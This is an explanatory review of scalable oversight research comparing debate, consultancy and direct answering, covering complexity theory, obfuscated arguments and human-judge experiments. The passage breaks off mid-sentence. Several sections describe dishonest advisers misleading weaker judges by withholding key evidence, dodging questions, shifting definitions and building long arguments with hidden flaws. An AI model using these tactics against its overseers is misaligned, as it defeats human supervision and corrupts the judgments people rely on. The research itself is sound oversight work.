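# Why the best AI oversight protocol changes with the task and with what the judge can see

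## The protocols and what counts as a reversal

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot do, or cannot check without help. Developers train today's language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or score answers and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. This method depends on raters who can tell a true answer from a false one. Where they can't, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), training teaches a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. An oversight protocol is a set of rules meant to get a reliable verdict even in these cases. The rules specify who argues, for which answer, and what the judge, a person or smaller model that is the weaker party, sees before deciding.

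Two protocols recur throughout the research. In debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. In consultancy, one strong model argues for one answer, and in some versions the judge may question the model. Experimenters compare both with direct answering, in which the judge decides alone. Which of the three is most accurate depends on the task and on whether the judge can see the material the question is about.

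### Why a weak judge might have to assess a strong model

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by what a human supervisor can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. A person cannot perform others but can recognise when a machine does them well, and their example is a robot doing a backflip. In a third group, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to spot, so neither demonstrations nor ratings are much use. For these tasks, they proposed adding a second AI system, as strong as the first, with an incentive to point out the flaws.

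They illustrated the idea with the board game Go. A novice cannot judge a single move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player. But a second copy can reply with a countermove, the first copy can answer that, and when the game ends the novice only has to see which side has the higher score.

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues defined, two AI systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which system won. Each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

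The 2018 proposal presented debate as a way to train models, after which a model could answer without debating. Most later experiments skip this training. They prompt existing models to argue and measure how often the judge picks the right answer. Judge accuracy in these experiments is therefore a proxy for how well debate works as a training method.

### One question under four protocols

Many of the experiments use QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset of questions about long texts, including science-fiction stories. An invented example of such a question is "Why does the pilot refuse to land?" Option A is that her fuel gauge has failed, and option B, the correct answer, is that she recognises the voice on the radio.

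In direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the two options. The question is about a fictional story, so general knowledge hardly helps. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "naive" judge, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls it "QA without article". In with-passage answering, the judge also reads the whole story but still has no adviser.

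In consultancy, a strong model that has read the story argues for one option. If the experimenter assigns it option A, it can quote a line in which the gauge flickers and omit the radio. The judge can ask questions, but only the model arguing for A answers them. In debate, a second copy of the model argues for option B and quotes the radio scene, which the first copy then has to explain away. The judge still hasn't read the story, but it has seen the passages that each side chose as most damaging to the other.

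Khan and colleagues added rules that affect how to interpret their results. Debaters wrote their arguments for each round simultaneously, seeing only the earlier rounds, and the judge could not see their private reasoning. A software tool checked every quotation against the story and marked the ones that matched. Debate and consultancy both ran for three rounds, with a total limit of 900 words of argument. Consultants could write 300 words a turn and each debater 150, so debate could not do better simply by showing the judge more text.

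| Protocol | Strong models | What the judge sees when the passage is hidden | What the judge sees on a closed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | None | Question and options | Question and options |
| With-passage answering | None | Question, options and full passage | Does not apply |
| Consultancy | One | Question, options, one side's arguments and chosen quotes | Question, options, one side's arguments |
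| Debate | Two, opposed | Question, options, both sides' arguments and chosen quotes | Question, options, both sides' arguments |

A closed question, in the last column, comes with answer options but no source text, so judge and advisers start from the same input.

### Hidden material and missing skill

The pilot question puts the judge at a disadvantage through information asymmetry, because the advisers have a story that the judge lacks. The judge need not be weak, and may do as well as the advisers if it is given the story. In a capability gap, by contrast, everyone sees the same material but the adviser is better at the task.

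Kenton and colleagues created both handicaps from one dataset, GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. In the closed version, the judge and debaters see the question and two answer options. In the other version, the debaters also receive an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which they may quote but the judge cannot read.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) formally defined the capability gap in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Each party has a capability κ, and its accuracy when working alone rises with κ. There is a gap if the judge's κ is below that of the better of two advisers, and a strong gap if it is below both. In practice, researchers test the judge and advisers on the same problems. The size of the gap varied widely between the pairs of models in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). On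 one set of logic puzzles, the adviser solved 62.5% alone and the judge 12.5%, while on programming problems, the adviser in another pair solved 73.7% and the judge 65.2%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead used general benchmark rankings, which they call a limited measure.

Jiang and colleagues argue that information asymmetry is a poor proxy for a capability gap, and the pilot question shows why. A verified quotation establishes what the story says, and the judge needs no special skill to read it. In a physics derivation, the judge can already see the disputed step, but it is bad at physics and must follow at least that part of the derivation to use an adviser's objection.

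### Who chooses the answer

With assigned roles, the experimenter decides which answer each model defends. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in this form and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They did this to model a worst case for RLHF, in which a model deliberately misleads its rater, and to start the judge at even odds, as in a debate between one right and one wrong answer.

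The choice makes consultancy a weak baseline. A judge who always believes an assigned consultant scores exactly 50%, however capable the consultant is. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, compared the arrangement to a one-round debate with one side removed at random. Kenton and colleagues also conceded that the baseline is probably easy to beat.

With open roles, the model chooses which answer to argue for. A judge who always believes an open consultant scores the same as the consultant would alone, which may be very good. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it favours and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues loosened the format further by having a proposer write a solution and a critic say whether it agrees, after which the judge labels the solution right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes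 that ordinary chatbot use is closest to consultancy, since a user typically reviews one model's answer. The model has normally chosen that answer itself, as in open consultancy.

The names of baselines also differ between papers. In Elasky and colleagues, "direct QA" means that a model solves the problem from scratch. Their closest equivalent to an unaided verdict is a condition in which the judge sees the proposer's solution but no further argument for it.

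### Floor, ceiling and gap recovered

On a hidden-passage task direct answering supplies a floor and with-passage answering a ceiling. The gap recovered is the part of the distance between them that a protocol closes:

gap recovered = (accuracy under the protocol − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Khan and colleagues reported a floor of 48% and a ceiling of 92.5% for model judges. These judges scored 54% under consultancy and 76% under debate, so consultancy recovered about 13% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and debate about 63%. Human judges had a floor of 60% and scored 78% under consultancy and 88% under debate. Against a ceiling of 89%, debate recovered 97% of the gap.

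That last figure is probably too high. Khan and colleagues took the 89% from the dataset's own annotators instead of having their human judges read the stories. They expected the true ceiling to be higher, because they had kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time got right. If the ceiling is 100%, debate recovered 70% of the gap.

A floor can also mislead if the unaided judge faces a harder choice than the advised one. Jiang and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions that exactly one of two strong models answered correctly. Their judges averaged 19.6% unaided and 49.2% after a debate between the two models. But the debate narrows the options to two, one of them correct, so guessing at random between them would score 50%. The shortlist alone would therefore give about the same thirty-point gain. Judges who instead read the same two models arguing independently averaged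 57.0%.

A closed question has no passage to give the judge, so a judge answering alone already sees all the material, and there is no separate ceiling of this kind.

### What has changed between conditions

Debate has usually outperformed consultancy with assigned roles, whether or not the judge could see everything. Kenton and colleagues found this on both hidden-passage and closed tasks. There are exceptions, such as Michael and colleagues' finding that debate had a clear advantage with human debaters but none when GPT-4 replaced them.

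The comparison between debate and direct answering changes most across tasks. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, when the passage was hidden from the judge, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than alone. On closed questions, debate helped some judges slightly, made no clear difference for others, and made the rest less accurate.

D is accuracy under debate minus accuracy under direct answering. A reversal requires D to be positive in one condition and negative in another, both by more than sampling noise would explain. If D is positive in the first condition and indistinguishable from zero in the second, debate's advantage has vanished. In the second condition, debate wastes computation if its advantage has vanished and lowers accuracy if there is a reversal. A small study with no significant difference in that condition may have too little data to distinguish these cases.

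In Kenton and colleagues' data, Gemini Pro 1.5 meets the definition of a reversal when judging debates between copies of itself, because debate produced a gain when the passage was hidden and a loss on closed questions. For the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0, the lead disappeared on closed questions but did not reverse (p = 0.1). Carro and colleagues measured a fall for Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% before debate to 78.9% after, but the p-value of 0.068 just misses the customary 5% threshold.

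Even a true reversal of this sort differs less from the earlier results than it seems to. On the hidden-passage tasks of Kenton and colleagues, every judge did best when it could read the passage itself. Debate worked better than having the judge answer alone without the passage, but worse than having the same judge answer alone with it. On a closed question, the unaided judge has all the evidence from the start, so direct answering there is more like answering with the passage than without it.

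### When advice pays

Some bookkeeping shows how the same advice can help one judge and hurt another. Ask the judge for an answer before any advice and again afterwards. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. Advice will spoil some of these; call that share of the right answers *h*, the loss rate. It will also put right some of the wrong ones; call that share of the wrong answers *c*, the correction rate. The judge finishes with the right answers it kept plus the wrong ones it repaired:

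accuracy after advice = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting *a* leaves a change of (1 − a)c − ah. That is positive only if

c/h > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the judge was right before the advice. The table uses invented figures for three judges, assuming that advice corrects 40% of each judge's errors and makes 10% of their right answers wrong.

| Accuracy unaided (a) | c/h must exceed | Accuracy after advice with c = 0.40, h = 0.10 | Change |
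|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.650 | +15 points |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.700 | +10 points |
| 0.85 | about 5.7 | 0.825 | −2.5 points |

Advice with a ratio of 4 helps the first judge a lot but slightly hurts the third, whose accuracy is 0.85. The third judge would break even if the loss rate fell from 10% to about 7% and the correction rate stayed the same. It could never gain more than 15 points, because it is wrong in only 15% of cases.

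Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same identity for self-correction, in which a model reconsiders its own answer without an adviser. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct began at 71.0% accuracy, spoiled 8.3% of its right answers, repaired 44.9% of its wrong ones and rose to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo spoiled only 3.2% of its right answers, but it began at 93.6%, where the repair rate must be more than 14.6 times the spoil rate for accuracy to rise. Its repair rate was only about 7.5 times its spoil rate, so its accuracy fell to 92.1%.

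A judge who can't see the passage is the easiest to help. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges put their initial credence between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so they were close to guessing. When a judge is purely guessing, the first answer has no bearing on the second. If the transcript leads such a judge to the right option with probability *p*, then c = p and h = 1 − p, and the condition becomes p > 0.5. Debate therefore helps if truth is even slightly more persuasive than falsehood. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy and lets the transcript override its own view needs *p* above 0.85. In the study by Khan and colleagues, debate brought judges to 76% accuracy, a 28-point gain over the 48% baseline, but the same result would be a nine-point loss for the judge that starts at 85%.

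The rates probably shift too. A judge that hasn't read the story is wrong because it lacks a fact, which a quotation can supply. If a judge has seen everything and is still wrong, its error is likely to be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a hint of this in three models. The most accurate, at 94%, corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while the other two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the data of Yang and colleagues contain a counterexample. On the exam questions of MMLU, GPT-4 Turbo had both the highest initial accuracy of eleven models (84.3%) and the highest correction rate (49.6%). Its accuracy still fell two points, because it also changed 11.6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

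Other papers use different names for these rates. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) calls the loss rate a corruption rate, while *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" for a narrower event, in which a person was right, the AI's advice was wrong and the person switched. The rates cannot be worked out from average accuracy alone. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the advice could have corrected a quarter of the wrong answers and spoiled none of the right ones, or corrected 55% of the wrong answers and spoiled a fifth of the right ones. Carro and colleagues can separate the two cases because they asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

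## Which tasks theory said debate should win (2018–2020)

Irving and colleagues based the original case for debate on complexity theory, not on measured rates of correction and loss. This branch of computer science sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The researchers replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm that makes no mistakes and gave the advisers unlimited computing power. Which questions the judge can then get right depends on how many advisers there are and how many turns they take.

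### What the judge can settle with no adviser, one or two

An algorithm counts as fast here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer by itself, such as whether a number is prime. In Irving and colleagues' analogy, P corresponds to the questions a judge can answer alone.

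NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check, even if finding the proof is much harder. One example is whether a very large sudoku has a solution. One adviser is enough for these questions. In the sudoku case, the adviser supplies a completed grid and the judge checks it, and if there is no solution, no grid will pass. In theory, then, consultancy is safe against lies, provided that the judge accepts only what it can check and that true claims have short proofs. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, relied on a practical version of this when they observed that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one.

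PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the number of turns is limited. There may be no short proof that an opening move wins, because the proof would have to cover every possible reply. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP and that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved either.

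In the table, H is the judge's algorithm, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Turns taken by advisers | A true claim has this form | Class | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Judge alone |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | One adviser |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP | One claim and one rebuttal |
| A number that grows with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Debate of many rounds |

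Irving and colleagues explained the two-turn case with a choice of holiday. Suppose the judge can compare any two destinations but cannot search the whole world for the best one. Alice suggests Alaska. If she were the only adviser, the judge could not tell whether somewhere better existed. But Bob can name any other place, and he wins if the judge prefers it. Alice can be sure of winning only if she opens with the best destination. This corresponds to "there is an x such that for every y" in the table, where x is Alice's destination and y is Bob's.

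In a longer debate, Bob might suggest a trip to Bali, Alice might reply that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob might answer that the express service takes two weeks. The judge hears one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, and can trust the outcome only because each side had an incentive to pick its strongest reply.

The 2018 theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge with whom optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because it relies on the standard result that any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula that alternates "there is" with "for every" and ends in a fast check H. Alice, who wants the judge to say yes, chooses the values after each "there is", and Bob, who wants a no, chooses those after each "for every". If the formula is true, Alice can respond to whatever Bob chooses so that H returns yes. If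 it is false, Bob can respond to Alice's choices so that H returns no. The debater who is right therefore wins under optimal play, and the judge runs H only once.

### Narrowing a large claim to one step

Counting the primes below a large number shows the mechanism at work. A judge can test any one number quickly but cannot test them all. Irving and colleagues had Alice state the total and the count for each half of the range, after which Bob says which half is wrong and Alice has to split that half again. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of trials with human debaters at OpenAI in late 2019, gave a miniature version in which the dishonest side claims that there are nine primes up to 20. There are eight. Carried down to a single number, with Alice as the liar, such a debate could go like this:

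| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 5 in 1–10, 4 in 11–20 | 1–10 (true count 4) |
| 1–10 | 5 | 3 in 1–5, 2 in 6–10 | 6–10 (true count 1) |
| 6–10 | 2 | 1 in 6–8, 1 in 9–10 | 9–10 (true count 0) |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

At each split, the judge checks that Alice's counts for the two halves add up to her total. The judge then checks that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. She could have put the false count somewhere else, but if a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must be wrong too. If she had started with eight, the correct count, she could have defended every half. For a range of a million numbers, the debate takes about twenty halvings, while a judge working alone would need a million tests.

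Irving and colleagues hoped that a person could judge in this way without understanding the subject. They imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to whether "the free functor is unique" follows from three statements that both sides accept: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. Someone who has never heard of a functor can see that it does. They expected this to make readers uneasy, and said experiments would have to show whether people can judge this way well.

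In the formal model, the judge sees the whole question, with nothing hidden, and the advisers' only advantage is that they can compute more. The theorem therefore concerns a capability gap. It implies that debate should help most on closed questions, where later experiments found the least benefit. The model also excludes the possibility that advice makes a judge worse, because its judge never errs and doesn't need the advisers when it can answer a question alone.

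Real judges make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues called the complexity classes only an analogy. They worried that a judge who already believes a falsehood may reject a sound rebuttal of it. They also pointed out that many judgments require weighing several weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. One debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works well if the parts combine in a simple way, such as addition, but they were not sure it works in general.

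### The experiment with hidden pixels

The experiment in the 2018 paper gave the advisers more knowledge than the judge, not more ability. It is hard to build advisers who are better than people at a task, so Irving and colleagues hid an image from the judge instead.

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to identify a digit from a few of its nonzero pixels, chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one claimed the true digit while the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not fake. The judge then picked the claimed digit that better fitted the revealed pixels. Irving and colleagues used a search program to play both sides instead of training debaters. Before each move, it tried ten thousand continuations against the judge.

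| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar commits to one digit | Debate, liar commits to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The big gains depend on the liar committing to a digit in advance. Irving and colleagues counted an image as lost if any of the nine wrong digits would have won for the liar, so the gains aren't explained by the judge having an easy guess between two options. But commitment does make the honest debater's job easier, because it reveals only two of the four pixels and can use both against the one digit the liar has named. If the liar names none, the judge chooses among all ten digits and the honest debater has to rule out nine at once. The gain over random pixels then falls from 37 points to 11.5.

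A judge who could not see the image did better with debate than with randomly chosen evidence. The revealed pixel plays the same role as a verified quotation in a hidden-passage task. But the experiment has no consultancy condition, so it cannot separate the value of an opponent from the value of well-chosen evidence.

A later blog post, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, supplies that comparison. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them under either protocol. They used three collections of images (digits, clothing and photographs), each both in its original form and processed to remove the simplest statistical cues. They could also weaken the advisers by making them pick at random from a longer or shorter list of their best moves. They mainly measured how often the first adviser committed to the true label, because a system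 trained this way would give the first adviser's answer when used.

Debate easily beat consultancy when the judge had been trained only on random cells. With advisers at full strength, its lead was between 4.8 and 22.9 points across the six sets of images. On the processed digits, the consultant committed to the right label 72.0% of the time and the first debater 93.0%. But the experimenters got 94.7% on the same digits by averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible set of four cells, without selecting any evidence. A strong consultant does badly because it looks for the rare cells that make the judge confidently wrong. An opponent who controls half the cells prevents this, and the experimenters attribute most of debate's advantage here to this. The theorem's mechanism, in which a rebuttal lets the judge settle harder questions, seems to have contributed little.

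Their other result supports the same conclusion. When they trained the judge on the evidence each protocol produced and let it see the adviser's claim, debate lost its lead over consultancy. On the ordinary digits, consultancy reached 94.4%. Debate reached 93.3% to 94.1% when each side revealed two cells at once, but only 88.3% to 88.9% when the sides alternated single cells over four turns. The experimenters found no clear explanation for the drop with more turns. The experiments used small networks and small images, and training the judge required correct labels, which are unavailable in the cases oversight is meant for. The post also suggests that arguments may help a judge that lacks computing power more than one that lacks evidence. If so, the experiments did not test the case the theorem covers.

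### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half of Alice's claim is false, because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power. In the trials at OpenAI, people played his role.

Barnes and colleagues used short, confusing physics puzzles that the debaters understood and the judges did not. In one, judges had to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Judges could read the whole puzzle, so the experiment tested debate when the debaters were more capable than the judge. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript.

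Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the talk away from the weak part of the argument. Barnes and colleagues therefore moved closer to the theorem. Each side made a few short claims, the other side objected, and one disputed claim became the whole subject of the next round. Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity, so that "the iceberg" included the air bubble in one round and excluded it in the next. To stop this, a new rule let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who did not know how the argument had gone since. (With people this took some improvisation, such as a teammate who had read only the earlier rounds.)

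None of these rules dealt with obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in December 2020. Such an argument is long and reaches a false conclusion through only a few mistakes. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistakes are. Barnes had already run into something similar while arguing both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She was fairly sure that, without friction, the jets must reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could not find the mistake in an argument that used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to conclude that one jet goes farther.

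Barnes and Christiano showed how to construct such arguments in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle, and she asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't. Bob knows this but has to guess which to attack, and Alice can split whichever he picks in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, the full argument has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false, and Bob finds it by guessing in about one debate in a thousand.

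Telling the judge to distrust any long argument that depends on every step would also count against honest arguments, which looked much the same in the physics trials. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. Inspecting a step is unlikely to tell the two kinds of argument apart, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is right, as is every step in an honest one. The honest debater may have excellent reasons to suspect the opponent's argument, such as long experience of similar problems, but be unable to put them in a form that a layperson could check.

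Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are also limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust conclusions only in a class called MA, in which one adviser writes out a complete proof and a judge who may toss coins checks it. MA is NP with a slightly better judge, so in the worst case debate loses the extra power that many rounds of rebuttal provided in the theorem. Debate could still help with arguments too long for a person to read, as long as they are short enough for the debaters to search for mistakes.

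How often the worst case arises is a separate question. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they published worked examples without win rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since treated the problem as one of unequal effort, in which the dishonest side can, with little effort, give the honest side a hard problem to solve. Later protocols are designed to remove that imbalance.

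### Four predictions

Put together, the theorem and the trials imply four things that an experiment could check:

1. If the judge can already solve the task alone, debate will not raise its accuracy.
2. If the judge cannot solve the task, but the debaters can split the disputed claim into steps that the judge can check, debate will beat direct answering even when the judge sees all the material. It will also beat consultancy where the right answer has no short proof.
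3. On tasks of that kind, the gain will grow with the number of rounds until the dispute reaches a step that the judge can check.
4. If neither debater can locate the flaw in a false argument, the gain will vanish, and further rounds will not restore it.

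## Human judges and passages they could not read (2022–2023)

An experiment on debate with human judges needs questions that the judges cannot answer alone but whose answers the experimenters already know. Long stories that the judges have not read are a convenient source of such questions. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, called these reading tasks a common stand-in for "sandwiching", a design that tests whether a non-expert with AI help can match an expert. In these tasks, the debaters' advantage over the judge is access to the story, rather than the greater capability assumed in the 2018 theorem. Researchers, mostly at New York University, ran three such studies in 2022 and 2023. In two of them, judges could also look at the story briefly, and debate did not help. In the third, judges saw only the passages that the debaters quoted, and debate beat consultancy.

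### The QuALITY questions

All three studies drew on *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 four-option questions about 381 English texts. The texts, most of them science-fiction stories, average about 5,000 words, counting punctuation marks. Twenty-two hired writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, wrote the questions after reading each text in full.

Two groups of readers then checked each question. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text. Another three or five read all of it with no time limit and said which wrong option was the most tempting. About half of the questions counted as hard, meaning that most of the hurried readers got them wrong. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers with unlimited time, the majority answer was right for 93.5% of the sample and 89.1% of the hard questions in it.

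A debate experiment needs a known right answer, a plausible wrong one, and evidence that skimming is not enough, and these checks provide all three. But Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, pointed out that if a debate runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the whole story, and the judge can read it and ignore the arguments.

It is less clear how much of a story a question requires. Pang and colleagues gave language models about 300 words from each text, picked for their similarity to the correct answer. The best model scored 78.3%, about 15 points below people, and they concluded that excerpts were not enough. But *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark that reused 202 of the questions, reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most of QuALITY. Pang and colleagues' own readers judged that a hard question needed a third of the text or more only 26.1%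 of the time. A debater can therefore often come close to settling a question by quoting the right paragraph, which makes QuALITY a favourable test for any protocol with verified quotations.

### Arguments alongside the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reduced each question to the right answer and one tempting wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for an assigned option in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. Neither side saw the other's argument. Each time a judge chose a writer's option, the writer earned a bonus of $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was incorrect, since a false case is harder to make.

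The judges were 194 crowd workers, three to a question, who earned $0.15 a task plus $0.40 for each right answer. They had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also had both sides' quotations, and some had the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the text. Parrish and colleagues broke down accuracy by how they had picked the wrong option:

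| Why the wrong option was tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fooled hurried readers and full readers found it the best distractor | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| It fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers found it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Judges who had both still did slightly better than judges with the story alone, so the conclusion that debate did not help depends on treating the quotations as part of the baseline. In most later experiments, quotations are part of the debate.

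Many judges may have disregarded the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 21 had chosen to ignore them, some after finding them misleading. These judges were no less accurate than the rest. Judges also tended to favour whichever side had more quotations. Time pressure seems unlikely to explain the result, since limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in a pilot.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired writers to rebut the existing arguments and chose 16 judges from a pilot group of 32. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, with the story available throughout. They answered once after the first arguments and again after the rebuttals.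 In a comparison condition, they saw the same story and quotations but no arguments.

Judges could also abstain. When the bonuses only mildly encouraged abstaining, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.8% with them, or 74.8% and 72.2% after the rebuttals. When the bonuses made it worth abstaining below 75% confidence, judges abstained on about a fifth to a quarter of questions, and the share of right answers was again two to three points lower with arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant, and 16 judges are too few to rule out a small effect in either direction.

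Poor writing does not seem to be the reason. Members of the research team rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and each type averaged above 7 out of 10. They also judged that 90% of the rebuttals supporting right answers, and 85% of those supporting wrong ones, clearly addressed the argument they were answering. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, seemed open to honest disagreement, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that these made the dataset especially difficult for debate.

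### Live debates with the story hidden

Michael and colleagues changed most of this design. Their judges saw only the excerpts that debaters quoted from the story. Their 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 members of the New York University debate team and six of the researchers. The questions came from the hard science-fiction subset, and the researchers left out any question that readers thought could be answered from a sentence or two of the story.

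Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. They then took turns, writing up to 750 characters each time, of which 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. After every round, the judge could ask questions, demand evidence and state a probability for each answer, and then had to either stop or accept a penalty for another round. A consultant could write twice as much, so a round of consultancy allowed as much text as a round of debate.

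The judge's score was

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who stopped immediately and gave even odds would score −1. Participants were paid by the hour regardless of their score, but they competed on leaderboards.

The table gives the results for all 413 sessions. The 95% intervals come from applying Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, to the published accuracies and session counts, assuming the sessions are independent.

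| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy (95% interval) | Average rounds | New quotation per round, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% (77–89%) | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% (64–82%) | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% (68–85%) | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% (70–87%) | 4.2 | 169 |

When people did the arguing, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04). This advantage was still barely significant after Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between judges (p = 0.049). Its 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

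The order of data collection may also have favoured debate. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers added consultancy only in June. When regular feedback sessions started, participants were experienced at judging human debates but still learning to judge consultancies. The statistical adjustment accounts for who was judging, but not for how much practice each judge had with each protocol.

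Michael and colleagues report that debates were also shorter, at 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. But debaters wrote more in each round, and multiplying average rounds by average characters per round suggests that debates contained nearly 90% as much argument as consultancies. The difference in evidence was larger. Debaters revealed 3.5% of a story on average, and consultants revealed 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges demand more evidence from a lone consultant because they have no other reason to trust a claim, whereas in a debate, an opponent's failure to refute a claim gives it some support.

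Under the scoring rule, judges averaged −0.89 in human debate and −1.24 in human consultancy. Consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, but they would have scored better by declaring even odds at the start, because the rule penalized extra rounds and they were sometimes confidently wrong. Debate judges were better calibrated, though they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

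The study had no separate group of judges answering alone, but its judges began close to even odds, so 50% is a reasonable floor. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% from debaters' opinions of whether the official answers were correct. On those figures, debate recovered 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and consultancy recovered 56%.

### How consultants hid the evidence

Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy of 74% therefore implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest, if the two cases were equally common. Michael and colleagues read through the mistakes and found that in 52% of those in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. (The percentages are consistent with only 25 mistakes in consultancies and 24 in debates, so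 a single case moves them by about four points.)

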